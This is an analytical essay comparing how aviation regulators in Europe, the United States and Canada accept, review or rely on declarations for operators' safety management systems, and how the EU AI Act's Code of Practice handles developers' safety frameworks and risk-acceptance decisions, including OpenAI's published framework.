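ORO.GEN.200 also requires declared operators to have a management system. They must keep to what they have declared and notify the authority of any changes. In the version of the form from Trafikstyrelsen, the Danish transport authority, the operator confirms, among other things, that its flight crew hold the required licences. The form also has a space for any recognised industry standard the operator follows, the body that certified it and the date of the last audit. An outside auditor may therefore have examined the operator's SMS even if the authority has not.

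EASA describes three purposes for a declaration: the operator acknowledges its responsibilities and confirms that it holds any approvals it needs, the authority learns that the operator exists, and the authority can then plan its oversight. ORO.DEC.100 does not require the operator to send its SMS manual, so the authority may at first know little about how the SMS works.

Under ARO.GEN.345, an authority that receives a declaration must verify that it contains all the required information and acknowledge receipt to the operator. If information is missing, or if the declaration indicates that the operator does not comply, the authority must tell the operator and request more information. It inspects the operator if necessary, and if the inspection confirms the problem, it raises a finding.

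The English text of the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency's page *corporate aviation surveillance* describes the same steps but says the authority certifies that it has "accepted" the declaration. That word could mislead an operator. The parallel EU rule for flying schools that declare, in EASA's *ARA.DTO.100 Declaration to the competent authority*, requires the authority to "acknowledge receipt". Certification would show that an inspector has found the SMS suitable, whereas an acknowledgement shows only that the authority has checked the form. The authority must still read the declaration, look for signs of non-compliance and reply.

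An operator that submits a declaration generally does not have to wait for this reply before flying. EASA makes an exception for certain low-visibility operations in which the crew relies on an enhanced vision system. These operators should declare at least 60 days in advance so that the authority can check the declaration before the operations begin. This exception suggests that authorities may ordinarily finish the check after the operator has started flying.

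The EU rules on aircrew make the same distinction between certified and declared organisations. Under EASA's *ARA.GEN.300 Oversight*, the authority verifies compliance before it issues a certificate, but for organisations that declare, it verifies continued compliance. In air operations, the 24-month limit on the planning cycle applies to certified organisations. For declared operators, the authority bases its oversight programme on the nature and complexity of the operator and the results of past oversight. It might therefore inspect an operator with a simple business and a good record less often than an airline. EASA's assessment tool can also be used for declared operators, and its principles may apply from the start of their operations.

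These operators can also adopt alternatives to EASA's published methods more easily. They must notify the authority of the alternatives they use, but they do not need its approval first. The authority can still raise a finding later if an alternative does not satisfy the rule.

These arrangements appear consistent with Annex 19, which does not require an acceptable SMS from operators that fly for their own purposes or do specialised work. Airlines are subject to this requirement and still need a certificate.

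From 27 March 2028, companies that load baggage, refuel aircraft or provide other ground handling at EU aerodromes covered by the EU's aviation safety law will also operate under a declaration. EASA says an airline should make sure that any ground handling company it hires has made its declaration and has the resources and competence for the work.

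## How the FAA moved from acceptance to declarations and surveillance

In Europe, an authority assesses an airline's SMS before it issues a certificate. In the United States, more than 1,800 commuter and charter companies will instead declare that their SMS complies, and FAA inspectors will check it afterwards. Most of these companies already hold certificates, which the FAA issued before it required them to have an SMS. The large airlines were the first that had to have an SMS, and the FAA used a more formal procedure for them.

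### Acceptance under the 2015 rule

The 2015 rule applied to about 90 airlines operating under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers large passenger and cargo carriers. The FAA had to approve each airline's implementation plan and later accept the SMS itself.

The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) explains why the agency accepts an airline's SMS but approves its plan. Pinnacle Airlines had objected to approval of plans because airlines change constantly and would have to wait for the agency before each change. The FAA agreed that airlines need to make changes, so it maintained that the SMS "should be accepted rather than approved". An airline would document its changes and send them to the FAA, which would give further guidance if they needed modification. The agency still required formal approval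 of the plan because it wanted more control over whether airlines would develop their SMSs properly and on time.

Certificate management teams, the FAA field offices that manage individual airlines' certificates, made the decisions. The FAA's *SMS for 121 Operators* lists guidance for these offices on approving the plan, validating the system, accepting it and overseeing it. Acceptance therefore involved validation, which meant checking the SMS against the requirements.

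The teams had to judge each SMS individually. A third of the airlines had ten or fewer aeroplanes, and a tenth had more than 270. The FAA said that large airlines typically had a safety committee in each division and another at corporate level, but that occasional meetings might be enough at a small airline, with the director of safety as the only support staff. It also said that compliance would depend on the facts of each case and that it would use its discretion in enforcing the rule.

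Section 5.7(a) of the FAA's current rule still refers to the FAA's finding that an airline's SMS was acceptable. It uses the phrase "an SMS acceptable to the FAA" to identify the existing airlines that had to revise their systems after 2024.

### What the 2024 rule requires of each group

The FAA proposed its second SMS rule in January 2023. In the final version, published in April 2024, it dropped plans to collect several documents.

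| Group | 2023 proposal | 2024 rule | When the FAA checks the SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing large airlines (Part 121) | Revise the SMS and submit the revisions for acceptance | Revise the SMS without submitting it for acceptance | During later surveillance |
| Existing commuter and charter operators (Part 135) and air-tour operators | Submit a statement of compliance | Submit a declaration of compliance | During later surveillance |
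| New applicants in these groups | Submit a statement of compliance with the application | Have an SMS that complies, with no separate statement | During certification or authorisation |
| Aircraft, engine and propeller manufacturers | Submit an implementation plan for approval | The same, with different deadlines | During development and again in operation |

The large airlines had to make only a few changes, such as adding a code of ethics and notifying other organisations of hazards that those organisations could address. If an airline sends its revised SMS to the FAA anyway, inspectors do not have to evaluate the design. The FAA's guidance for inspectors, *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2025), leaves that evaluation to routine oversight.

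The FAA does assess a new operator's SMS before the operator starts flying, using the same procedures as for its other requirements. For a new charter company, inspectors have separate sets of questions on safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. They ask about the design of the SMS first and its performance later. An air-tour company needs a letter of authorisation rather than an operating certificate, and an inspector verifies its SMS when it applies for the letter.

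Even here, the FAA does not require separate acceptance of the SMS, as its *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024) confirms. The applicant learns the result when it receives its certificate or letter, much as a new European airline does.

Charter applicants whose applications were already pending are an exception. According to the FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025), they have until May 2027 to implement an SMS and declare compliance, so some could receive a certificate before an inspector has assessed their SMS.

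The FAA still reviews manufacturers in stages. Its *Implementation Plan Approval, Verification, and Evaluation of Safety Management Systems* (2024) directs staff to approve the manufacturer's plan, verify that the manufacturer has developed the SMS, and then evaluate the SMS in operation.

### What a declaration of compliance contains and does

A declaration of compliance is a short document that gives the company's name, address and certificate number, if it has one, and states that the company has developed and implemented an SMS that meets Part 5. The accountable executive or another senior manager signs it. The FAA expected 2,563 companies to submit declarations. It estimated that each declaration would take two hours to prepare and that the SMS documentation itself, which the company keeps, would take about 32 hours to write.

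The company must finish building its SMS before it signs, so the declaration describes a system that already exists, whereas an implementation plan describes one the company intends to build.

When a declaration arrives, the company's FAA inspector acknowledges it under the local office's usual procedure, then ticks a box and enters the accountable executive's name in the Safety Assurance System, the FAA's oversight database. The office keeps the declaration as a permanent record. The main practical effect of a declaration is that the FAA then adds questions about the SMS to the set that inspectors use for that company.

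The FAA's guidance states that acknowledgement "does not constitute FAA approval or acceptance of the organization's SMS". A company does not have to send its SMS manual with the declaration, and if it sends one, the inspector need not evaluate it at that stage. Many companies put their SMS procedures in a general manual that the FAA must approve or accept for other reasons. The FAA says that approving or accepting such a manual does not mean it has accepted the SMS.

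The FAA first checks a company's SMS during routine surveillance, and its guidance sets no deadline for that check. The FAA warns that the company may hear nothing about its SMS until inspectors ask for its procedures before an inspection.

An existing charter company's permission to fly comes from its certificate, not from the declaration. The declaration also does not relax any other rule. The FAA tells its staff that a company cannot simply decide to accept a risk instead of complying with a regulation or applying for an exemption.

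If an inspector later finds that the SMS does not comply, the company has violated Part 5, but its flights do not automatically become illegal. The FAA had proposed wording that would have prohibited all operations while a company was out of compliance, making each flight a new violation. The FAA had not intended this, so it removed the wording from the final rule.

### Why the FAA dropped acceptance

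The FAA gave two main reasons for not requiring large airlines to submit their revised SMSs for acceptance. It could check compliance with the new requirements using its existing oversight methods and tools, and section 5.7(d) required airlines to provide, on request, all the information needed to show that their SMS complied. Section 5.9(d) places the same duty on charter and air-tour operators.

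The FAA made a similar argument about the proposed statement of compliance for new applicants. It already checks during certification whether an applicant meets its other rules, and it saw no need for a special document about the SMS rule. Dropping the statement would also make the SMS rule match the terms the FAA normally uses in certification, which would reduce the risk of confusion.

These reasons are most convincing for the large airlines. The FAA had already accepted their SMSs, the changes were limited, and inspectors were visiting them regularly. It would have made little sense to repeat the acceptance process only because an airline had added a code of ethics.

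They are weaker for charter companies, because the FAA had never reviewed an SMS for most of them. Only 45 charter and commuter operators were in its voluntary programme in October 2023. Section 5.9(d) lets an inspector ask for evidence but does not ensure that anyone asks soon after the declaration arrives.

There is still a good argument for inspecting these companies' SMSs later. Charter companies are already flying when they set up an SMS, so after some months they have hazard reports, risk assessments and records of changes. An inspector can use these to check whether people follow the procedures. This only helps if an inspector does come, and comes early enough to correct a bad design.

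Workload may also have mattered, although the FAA did not give it as a reason. The 2015 rule covered about 90 airlines. The 2024 rule added about 28 times that number of charter and air-tour operators, and 59 percent of the charter and commuter operators had fewer than ten employees. One commenter called staffing at the FAA's local offices critically low. Others complained of poor training and of inspectors who interpreted the same guidance differently. The FAA replied that it was training inspectors to validate SMSs through normal surveillance and had updated its guidance.

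### The objection that nobody could consult the FAA first

Several groups, including the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association and the National Air Transportation Association, wanted companies to introduce their SMSs in phases. They objected that operators would have no chance to consult the FAA before it began overseeing their SMSs, and might fail to comply as a result. Phasing in the systems would also have given inspectors time to learn them.

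The FAA rejected the phased approach but extended the deadline for existing charter and air-tour operators from 24 months to 36. It said the extra time would help address the concern about consultation. It also cited the experience the agency and industry had gained since 2015 and the help available from industry associations and private consultants. Operators could still contact the FAA for assistance "as appropriate".

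This reply only partly answers the objection. An operator can use an extra year to read the guidance and improve its procedures, but it still won't know whether an inspector will consider them adequate. The FAA later confirmed that inspectors will not review an SMS before a company implements it and local offices may or may not contact companies about the new rule.

The final rule includes an example that shows why a small company might want an earlier answer. A hypothetical air-tour operator has two helicopters and four pilots. One pilot reports an unmarked power line across a canyon on the tour route. The company finds that hitting the line would be catastrophic and that the route makes an encounter likely, so it changes the route and tells the pilots. It must then check that the new route is working, and it can keep all its records in a notebook. The FAA presents this as an SMS scaled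 to a small company.

A real operator might copy this approach but not check whether its pilots keep to the new route. An inspector who reviewed the SMS in advance might notice the omission. Under the 2024 rule, the operator may learn of it only after a senior manager has signed a legal declaration that the SMS complies.

Consultants cannot give an official answer either. Some commenters asked the FAA to approve SMS consultants or appoint outside specialists to act on its behalf, but it declined to set up such a programme or approve any provider's services in advance. An operator may hire a consultant to develop its SMS and run parts of it, but remains fully responsible for compliance.

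### The SMS Voluntary Program

The FAA also has a programme for organisations that want an SMS even though Part 5 does not require them to have one. It began in 2007 as a pilot project, mainly for large airlines, and became the SMS Voluntary Program in 2015. By October 2023 it had 72 participants, including 24 repair stations and the 45 charter and commuter operators. A related programme had 30 manufacturers, but the FAA had accepted the SMSs of only five.

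Since the 2024 rule made an SMS compulsory for charter companies, the main voluntary programme has been for other organisations, such as repair stations, pilot schools, crop sprayers and companies that share ownership of business aircraft. The FAA's *Safety Management System (SMS)* (2026) promotes the programme as a way to prevent accidents, attract staff and qualify for certain contracts. New volunteers now submit a declaration after they have implemented their SMS, as companies covered by the rule do.

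The FAA still uses the term "accepted" for some manufacturers' SMSs. *Order 8120.25* distinguishes between an SMS that Part 5 requires and one "accepted by the FAA under the voluntary SMS program".

A company recognised under the voluntary programme must still comply with Part 5 once it applies to that company. Commenters had asked for credit for SMSs that the FAA or a private body had already reviewed. The FAA replied that no earlier certification, approval or acceptance replaced the duty to meet Part 5. It advised companies with an existing SMS to compare it with the new requirements and fill any gaps.

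A charter company with a letter from the voluntary programme can rely on it until 28 May 2027, or until it revises its SMS and submits a declaration, whichever comes first. The inspector then replaces the voluntary programme with the declaration in the company's database entry. The FAA treats the declaration the same whether or not it had previously reviewed the company's SMS. The earlier work should make compliance easier, but it gives the company no special legal status.

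The FAA took a similar position in 2015, when large airlines in the pilot project asked for credit. It required them to compare their systems with the new rule, but those with a validated plan could submit a shorter analysis instead of repeating the whole plan. The FAA gave no automatic credit for audits by the International Air Transport Association or for general quality standards, because it had not reviewed and accepted those systems.

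In June 2025, the FAA and EASA signed new guidance for US repair stations that also hold EASA approval. These stations must have an SMS that meets at least the requirements of Part 5, and the FAA says that participating in its voluntary programme satisfies this condition. Since new participants join by declaration, a US repair station can apparently meet a European condition without the FAA first reviewing its SMS.

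### Whether this satisfies Annex 19

Annex 19 requires the SMS of an airline or charter company in international commercial air transport to be acceptable to its State. Several commenters complained that Part 5 differed from the annex and might force companies to run two systems. The FAA answered that the annex applies to States, which can implement it through their own legal systems. It said that national rules satisfy the annex if they include every element of ICAO's SMS framework, and that Part 5 does.

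That answer is about what an SMS contains. Acceptability is a requirement separate from the framework, and the FAA does not explain in its discussion of consistency with ICAO how a declaration would satisfy it. The phrase "made acceptable" appears elsewhere in the rule, in a comment from the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer, which cited it to argue that the FAA should not regulate foreign design organisations. The FAA agreed with Embraer but did not discuss what the phrase required of American operators.

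One possible defence rests on how the FAA uses the word "acceptable" in other rules. The FAA's *General Technical Administration* (2020) advises that people should be able to show, if asked, that their methods would be acceptable to the agency. It gives the example of a mechanic who tightens bolts with a calibrated torque wrench rather than by feel. The mechanic's method can be acceptable before an inspector has seen it. On this reading, a charter company's SMS could be acceptable from the start, and section 5.9(d) would allow the FAA to demand proof.

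This defence is harder to sustain because ICAO's guidance on similar wording in Annex 6 calls for a specific review or evaluation. The FAA receives a declaration without such a review and expressly states that its acknowledgement is not an acceptance. Until inspectors examine the SMS, the agency has only the company's opinion that it complies.

New applicants raise little difficulty because the FAA assesses their SMSs before they begin operations. Existing airlines also raise little difficulty, because the FAA accepted their SMSs under the 2015 rule and continues to monitor them. The doubtful cases are existing charter companies that fly internationally and pending applicants that receive a certificate first, in the period between their declaration and the first proper evaluation. Charter companies and air-tour operators that fly only within the United States are outside this part of the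 annex.

If inspectors then clearly conclude through surveillance that the SMS meets Part 5, that surveillance could reasonably count as the review that ICAO expects. Routine surveillance also fits the annex's new requirement that States assess SMSs periodically. But the FAA's guidance does not require inspectors to issue a decision accepting the SMS after that first evaluation, so a company might never receive an explicit answer.

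The FAA departs more clearly from Annex 19 on repair stations. The annex covers maintenance organisations that serve international operators, but the FAA does not require repair stations to have an SMS. EASA, Airbus and the US accident investigation agency supported extending Part 5 to them, while two trade associations called the idea redundant and expensive. The FAA acknowledged that the annex applies to maintenance organisations but said it was still collecting data on whether the benefits would justify the costs.

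The FAA has not returned to acceptance since 2024. In its July 2025 guidance, it explicitly stated the limits of an acknowledgement. In June 2026, it still listed May 2027 as the deadline for existing charter and air-tour operators. The FAA also told prospective volunteers that ICAO recognises an SMS that complies with Part 5. But ICAO does not accept individual companies' SMSs, so this recognition cannot replace a decision by the State.

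## Phased implementation and transition periods

"Phasing in" an SMS can mean staged implementation or a transition period. In staged implementation, an organisation builds its SMS in steps and the authority checks each one. Canada gave its airlines about three years, starting in 2005, and its inspectors reviewed a new part of each airline's SMS every year. A transition period only gives organisations a later deadline. Existing American charter companies have until May 2027 to build an SMS, and the FAA does not have to look at it before then.

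An authority can set both a final deadline and an interim one. The FAA's 2015 rule gave large airlines three years to put a safety management system in place, but required them to have an approved implementation plan by the end of the first year.

### The implementation plan in Annex 19

Under standard 4.1.2 of Annex 19, the State must ensure that each service provider "develops a plan to facilitate SMS implementation". The standard does not require the provider to submit the plan or the State to approve it, and it sets no deadline for implementation. It is older than Amendment 2, which barely changed its wording. In its assessment of the amendment, ICAO estimated that newly covered organisations such as heliports would need one to two years to implement an SMS, or less if they started before their national rules came out.

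An implementation plan normally starts from a gap analysis, in which the organisation compares what it already does with what the rules require. ICAO's *SMS Gap Analysis for Service Providers* is a form with questions on each of the twelve SMS elements, starting with whether the provider has a safety policy. The provider answers each one and records its progress. An airline might find that it already investigates incidents but has no policy to protect employees who report their own mistakes. Writing that policy then becomes a task in the plan, with a person responsible and a date.

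ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* (2013) arranged these tasks in four phases lasting about five years in total. In the first year, the provider appointed an accountable executive, did the gap analysis and wrote the plan. In the second, it set its safety policy, assigned responsibilities and prepared for emergencies. The third phase lasted 18 months and covered hazard reporting, investigations and risk management. In the last 18 months, the provider extended its data collection to less serious events and completed its training and audit programmes. The order matters because a provider cannot analyse hazard reports until it can collect them.

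The fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual (SMM)* replaced the 2013 edition in 2018. It kept the gap analysis and the implementation plan but dropped the four phases, so each provider now chooses an order and pace to suit its resources and existing systems. A 2019 advisory circular, *SMS Gap Analysis Checklist and Guidance on SMS Implementation Plan*, still presented the four phases as an example and recommended them as a manageable series of steps.

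### Canada's four stages

Canada was the first country to require aviation SMSs by regulation, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Air Transportation Safety* (2008). The rules took effect on 31 May 2005 for airlines and the companies that maintained their aircraft, 74 companies in all. Transport Canada, the federal transport department, had tested SMSs in pilot projects and concluded that companies needed to introduce them in stages.

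Transport Canada phased in its safety management system (SMS) requirements through an exemption. Its *Implementation Procedures Guide* (2005) explains that existing companies could postpone full compliance if they met the conditions of each stage on time. A company that declined the exemption had to comply fully within 30 days. New companies that applied after the rules took effect needed a complete SMS from the start.

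Transport Canada published this timetable for the stages:

| Stage | When | What the company showed Transport Canada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 3 months of the regulation | Names of the accountable executive and the person building the SMS, a signed commitment, a gap analysis and a project plan |
| 2 | 1 year after the first stage | A documented safety management plan, and processes for reporting occurrences and managing the risks they revealed |
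| 3 | 2 years after the first stage | A process for finding hazards before anything went wrong |
| 4 | 3 years after the first stage | Training, quality assurance and emergency preparedness |

At the first stage, when the company had shown only an intention to build an SMS, Transport Canada reviewed its package and replied within 90 days. Transport Canada's signature on the company's form meant that it agreed with the project plan. The plan included dates for both the company's work and the inspectors' reviews. The company could change those dates only with the inspector's agreement, and it could not go beyond the deadline for the stage.

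At each later stage, the company had to satisfy Transport Canada that the required parts were in place, in a review the department called an "acceptance validation". An airline could therefore learn after a year that its reporting procedure was inadequate, two years before its complete SMS was due.

The federal auditors examined 21 files from the second stage. They found that inspectors had largely followed the procedures and, in some cases, had identified deficiencies and made sure the companies corrected them. The inspectors concluded that all 74 companies had the processes required at that stage. This is good evidence that the checks took place, but weaker evidence that the SMSs worked, because Transport Canada planned to assess their effectiveness only after the fourth stage.

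The checks also used a lot of inspectors' time. Transport Canada had moved staff from traditional audits and inspections to SMS work without measuring how many fewer traditional audits and inspections it was doing. Most regional teams said they needed more direction on how to do the validations. The department had not worked out how many inspectors it needed, and the number of inspectors and engineers had fallen by 8 percent in five years. Canada had more than 2,000 air operators, so most of the work was still to come.

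In October 2007, Transport Canada still hoped that every aviation organisation it regulated would have an SMS by 2010. When the auditors reported, its target for small operators was March 2009. Canada's House of Commons later heard that the rules for these operators would not take effect until January 2011 at the earliest, to give them more time to prepare. Transport Canada's undated *Implementation schedule* describes plans to assess airports and air navigation providers in 2012 and 2013. Before extending the rules further, the department wanted to verify that its inspectors and the industry were ready.

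In January 2024, air taxi and charter operators were still not required to have an SMS, and Transport Canada had no timetable for introducing a requirement, according to AIN's *Transport Canada Looks To Update SMS Regs* (2024). Staged checks had been manageable for 74 relatively large companies, but Canada had not extended them to its many small ones. The heavy workload of the first group may have contributed to the delays, as may other factors, including the operators' own readiness.

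### The plans the FAA required

The FAA's 2015 rule gave large airlines six months to submit an implementation plan and three years to put the SMS into operation. Industry groups had asked for 9 to 18 months to write the plan, and several doubted that the agency could review about 90 plans consistently. The FAA pointed to its pilot project, in which airlines had taken about a year on average to complete a plan and get it approved. It kept the six-month limit for submission and set a 12-month limit for approval.

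The FAA's instructions to inspectors, *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2015), describe an airline's implementation plan as a roadmap that need not be complex. The plan had to address each Part 5 requirement that applied to the airline. If the airline already met a requirement, it cited the manual or other document that showed this. If not, it described what it would do, who would be responsible and when it expected to finish.

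The local FAA office checked whether the plan was complete and realistic. A national SMS office then reviewed it, considering among other things whether the airline had assigned enough people to the work. Inspectors could comment informally on drafts, so an airline could learn that its schedule was too optimistic without waiting for a formal rejection.

Both offices also had to consider the FAA's own workload. A plan that scheduled every part of the SMS for evaluation in the month before the final deadline would have been unrealistic, even if the airline could have met it. Airlines needed approval to change their plans, and the FAA warned its staff not to let all the dates move to the end of the three years.

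The FAA returned rejected plans with comments. An airline without an acceptable plan by the approval deadline was in violation of the rule. Once the FAA had approved a plan, inspectors monitored whether the airline followed it. They still had to decide later whether to accept the SMS itself.

The 2024 rule required plans from aircraft, engine and propeller manufacturers too. From the date the rule took effect, existing certificate holders had six months to submit a plan and have 36 months to implement the SMS. The FAA had proposed that they finish by 27 December 2025, but manufacturers considered this too soon and objected to fixed calendar dates. The FAA extended the deadlines, although EASA had cautioned that doing so could delay American compliance with Annex 19.

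Each plan must be based on a short description of the company's processes, products, operating environment and staff. The plan must explain how the company will meet Part 5, whether with existing procedures or new ones. Unlike the 2015 rule, the 2024 rule sets no deadline for FAA approval of the plan.

A company applying for a production certificate, which allows it to manufacture an approved design, must also submit a plan. The FAA will not issue the certificate until it has received the plan, but the company does not have to put its SMS into operation first and has 36 months from submission to do so. Receipt of the plan therefore has a legal effect, because it removes an obstacle to the certificate even if the FAA has not yet judged the contents. The company must still get the plan approved, and the FAA can ask for evidence that the company is following it.

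The FAA declined to introduce stages for charter and air-tour operators but extended their deadline from 24 months to 36, to 28 May 2027. It considered this more consistent with the time it had given large airlines. Commenters had asked for three to five years. Large airlines had an approved plan for the last two of their three years, but charter and air-tour operators do not have to submit one, so a charter company can reach its deadline without the FAA having seen any of its preparations.

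Annex 19 requires the United States to ensure that each charter company that flies internationally develops an implementation plan. A sensible company will write one, but the 2024 rule does not require it, so it is unclear whether the rule satisfies Annex 19.

### Europe's two years to correct findings

The European Union also gave existing organisations two years to adapt when it extended its SMS rules. Regulation (EU) 2021/1963 introduced the requirements for maintenance organisations, which had from 2 December 2022 to 2 December 2024. Design and production organisations had from 7 March 2023 to 7 March 2025. Regulation (EU) 2022/201 sets out their duties, and Regulation (EU) 2022/203 sets out the corresponding duties of the authorities.

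The new requirements applied from the start of each transition period, and existing certificates remained valid. An authority could therefore audit a repair company in 2023 and raise a finding if the company had no process for identifying hazards. Because this was a new requirement, the company could take until the end of the transition period to correct the problem, instead of the usual three months. If it had not done so by then, the authority had to revoke, suspend or limit its certificate.

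This meant that European organisations, unlike American charter companies, could learn from a formal finding what was missing while they still had time to fix it without losing their certificate. The benefit depended on when the inspectors came, because a company audited in the last month had little time left. Unlike Canada's, the European regulations did not set out a series of stages with a required submission and review at each one.

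### The AI Act's dates

The AI Act also sets different dates for new and existing products, but the date depends on when a model was released rather than when a company was certified. The table compares the Act's dates with those in aviation.

| Who or what | Rules apply from | What the authority sees on the way | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US airlines, 2015 rule | 9 March 2015 | A plan by 9 September 2015, approved by 9 March 2016 | 9 March 2018 |
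| Large US airlines, 2024 changes | 28 May 2024 | No required submission | 28 May 2025 |
| Existing US manufacturers | 28 May 2024 | A plan by 28 November 2024 | 28 May 2027 |
| Existing US charter and air-tour operators | 28 May 2024 | No required submission before the declaration | 28 May 2027 |
| Existing EU maintenance organisations | 2 December 2022 | Whatever its audits cover | 2 December 2024 |
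| Existing EU design and production organisations | 7 March 2023 | Whatever its audits cover | 7 March 2025 |
| AI models released after 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Informal contact in the first year | Compliance due on release, enforceable from 2 August 2026 |
| AI models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | No implementation plan | 2 August 2027 |

Under the dates on the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, a developer that released a model in September 2025 had to comply immediately, but the Commission could not fine it until August 2026. If it had released the model in July 2025, it would have had until August 2027 to comply.

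The later date probably affects a signatory's Model Reports more than its Framework. A signatory that has since released a new model with systemic risk should already have a Framework but may still have no Model Report for an older model.

For the first year, the European Commission promised to help providers comply instead of enforcing the rules. In its notice *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it said the AI Office would work closely with providers, particularly signatories of the Code. It expected providers releasing new models to collaborate informally with the office's technical staff. It also said that the office would treat signatories as acting in good faith during that year if they did not implement every commitment immediately.

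In principle, this gave AI developers the early consultation that American charter operators had asked for. A developer could show the AI Office a draft Framework, learn that its risk tiers were too vague and rewrite them before the office could penalise it. But the Commission did not set a timetable for these contacts or require the office to answer in writing. A developer could not treat the office's silence as agreement, whereas a Canadian airline had a signature on its project plan.

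The Commission expects providers that have not signed the Code to report how they intend to comply with the Act. These reports are the closest equivalent to an airline's implementation plan, and the AI Office can ask questions about them. But the Commission does not describe any procedure for approving the reports or checking a provider's progress against agreed dates.

An airline's implementation plan is useful to an inspector because it gives a completion date for each missing process, so the inspector can return on that date and check whether the process exists. The forecasts in a signatory's Framework cover when its models will reach a higher risk tier, not when the company will have a working system for managing risk.

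There were few enough AI developers for a similar arrangement to be possible. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had expected at most about 15 providers, compared with the 74 companies in Canada's first group. Staffing would have been a more serious constraint, as it was in Canada, because the AI Office would have needed people able to judge each stage while the methods were still changing. The EU chose a year of informal help, and the office could start making formal requests for information only when that year ended on 2 August 2026.

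## How a developer submits its framework to the AI Office

A developer that has signed the Code writes its Framework, approves it internally and gives the AI Office a copy. It can then release its model without waiting for a reply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out these steps in Commitment 1 of the Safety and Security chapter. Its four measures cover creating the Framework (1.1), implementing it (1.2), updating it (1.3) and notifying the AI Office of it (1.4).

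### Notifying the Commission of a model

The first deadline in Commitment 1 depends on a separate duty in Article 52 of the AI Act. A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model's training passes the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk or the provider learns that it will.

A developer can often tell well before training ends whether its model will reach the computation threshold for notification. Training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate computing resources in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The notification must include the estimated amount of computation and how the developer estimated it, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

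A provider can also use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk group despite crossing the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the provider has owed those duties since the model met the threshold. The FAQ does not mention any pause in the duties while the Commission decides, so a signatory that waits for an answer before writing its Framework could miss the Code's deadlines.

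### Creating and confirming the Framework

Measure 1.1 requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework that takes into account the models the signatory is developing, offering or using. The signatory must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever is earlier. A signatory places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, for example through an app, a download or a cloud service.

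The Code's glossary defines a confirmed Framework as one that has received "required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". These procedures are the developer's own, so the developer, not the AI Office, confirms the Framework. The Code does not specify who must give the approvals, so it could be a board committee or the chief executive. But each Framework must describe how the developer will determine that an updated version is confirmed, so the AI Office can see the process.

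OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its safety practices fit new legal requirements in the EU and California. Various senior managers can propose updates to the framework, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. The framework does not specify whose approval counts as confirmation.

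### What the AI Office and the public receive

Under Measure 1.4, the signatory must give the AI Office access to an unredacted version of its Framework within five business days of confirming it. The same deadline applies to every update. The European Commission requires providers to submit the documents through EU SEND, a platform that protects their confidentiality. Measure 1.4 does not require the AI Office to acknowledge the Framework, comment on it or approve it.

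These deadlines can leave the AI Office very little time with a Framework before release. If a developer confirms its Framework two weeks before release and then takes all five business days to give the office access, the office receives it about one week before the model reaches the public. EASA requires 90 days' notice from a new airline. The developer can also release the model without waiting for the office to review the Framework, or even open it.

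The public may see less of the Framework than the AI Office does. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out anything that would make their safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. A signatory does not need to publish a summary if all its models qualify as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's criteria for comparing models.

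OpenAI calls the *Frontier Governance Framework* its public summary, which implies that a fuller Framework exists. The summary defines three tiers for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, except harmful manipulation. It contains no estimate of when OpenAI's models will reach a higher tier and no list of the safeguards that each tier would require. The Code requires the Framework itself to include both.

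OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that measures such as monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The Code lets signatories use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for manipulation. If the full Framework has the same gap, it would appear to fall short of Measure 4.1. The AI Office could raise this with OpenAI, but the Code does not require it to do so before OpenAI releases a model.

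### Implementing the Framework before release

Under Measure 1.2, the developer must assess a model's risks throughout its life. During development, it runs quick tests, which can be automated, at the points its Framework specifies. Before release, it must also complete a full assessment in four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that could come from the model.
2. It analyses each of them, using evaluations of the model and other evidence.
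3. It determines whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Suppose a model can plan and carry out an attack on a test network with little human help. The developer estimates how likely someone is to use this ability for a serious attack and how much harm could follow. It decides the risk is too high, so it trains the model to refuse such requests and limits the most capable version to vetted users. It must then test whether attackers can get around these safeguards before reconsidering the release.

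The developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For example, if it has already studied how criminals use AI models in cyber attacks, it can reuse that work, but it still has to evaluate what the new model can do.

### What "acceptance" means in the Code

The third step, which the Code calls "systemic risk acceptance determination", is the developer's own finding under Commitment 4 that its model's risks are acceptable. Someone from aviation could take the term to mean an authority's decision to accept a company's safety system.

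Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to justify its criteria in the Framework and apply them to each identified risk and to the overall risk. The signatory must also include a safety margin, which should allow for evaluations that missed some of the model's capabilities, later improvements in those capabilities, and users who get around the safeguards. A model that scores just below a tier in testing may therefore need that tier's safeguards. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

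Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the signatory itself has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, it must take steps such as holding the model back, restricting access or withdrawing it, and then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

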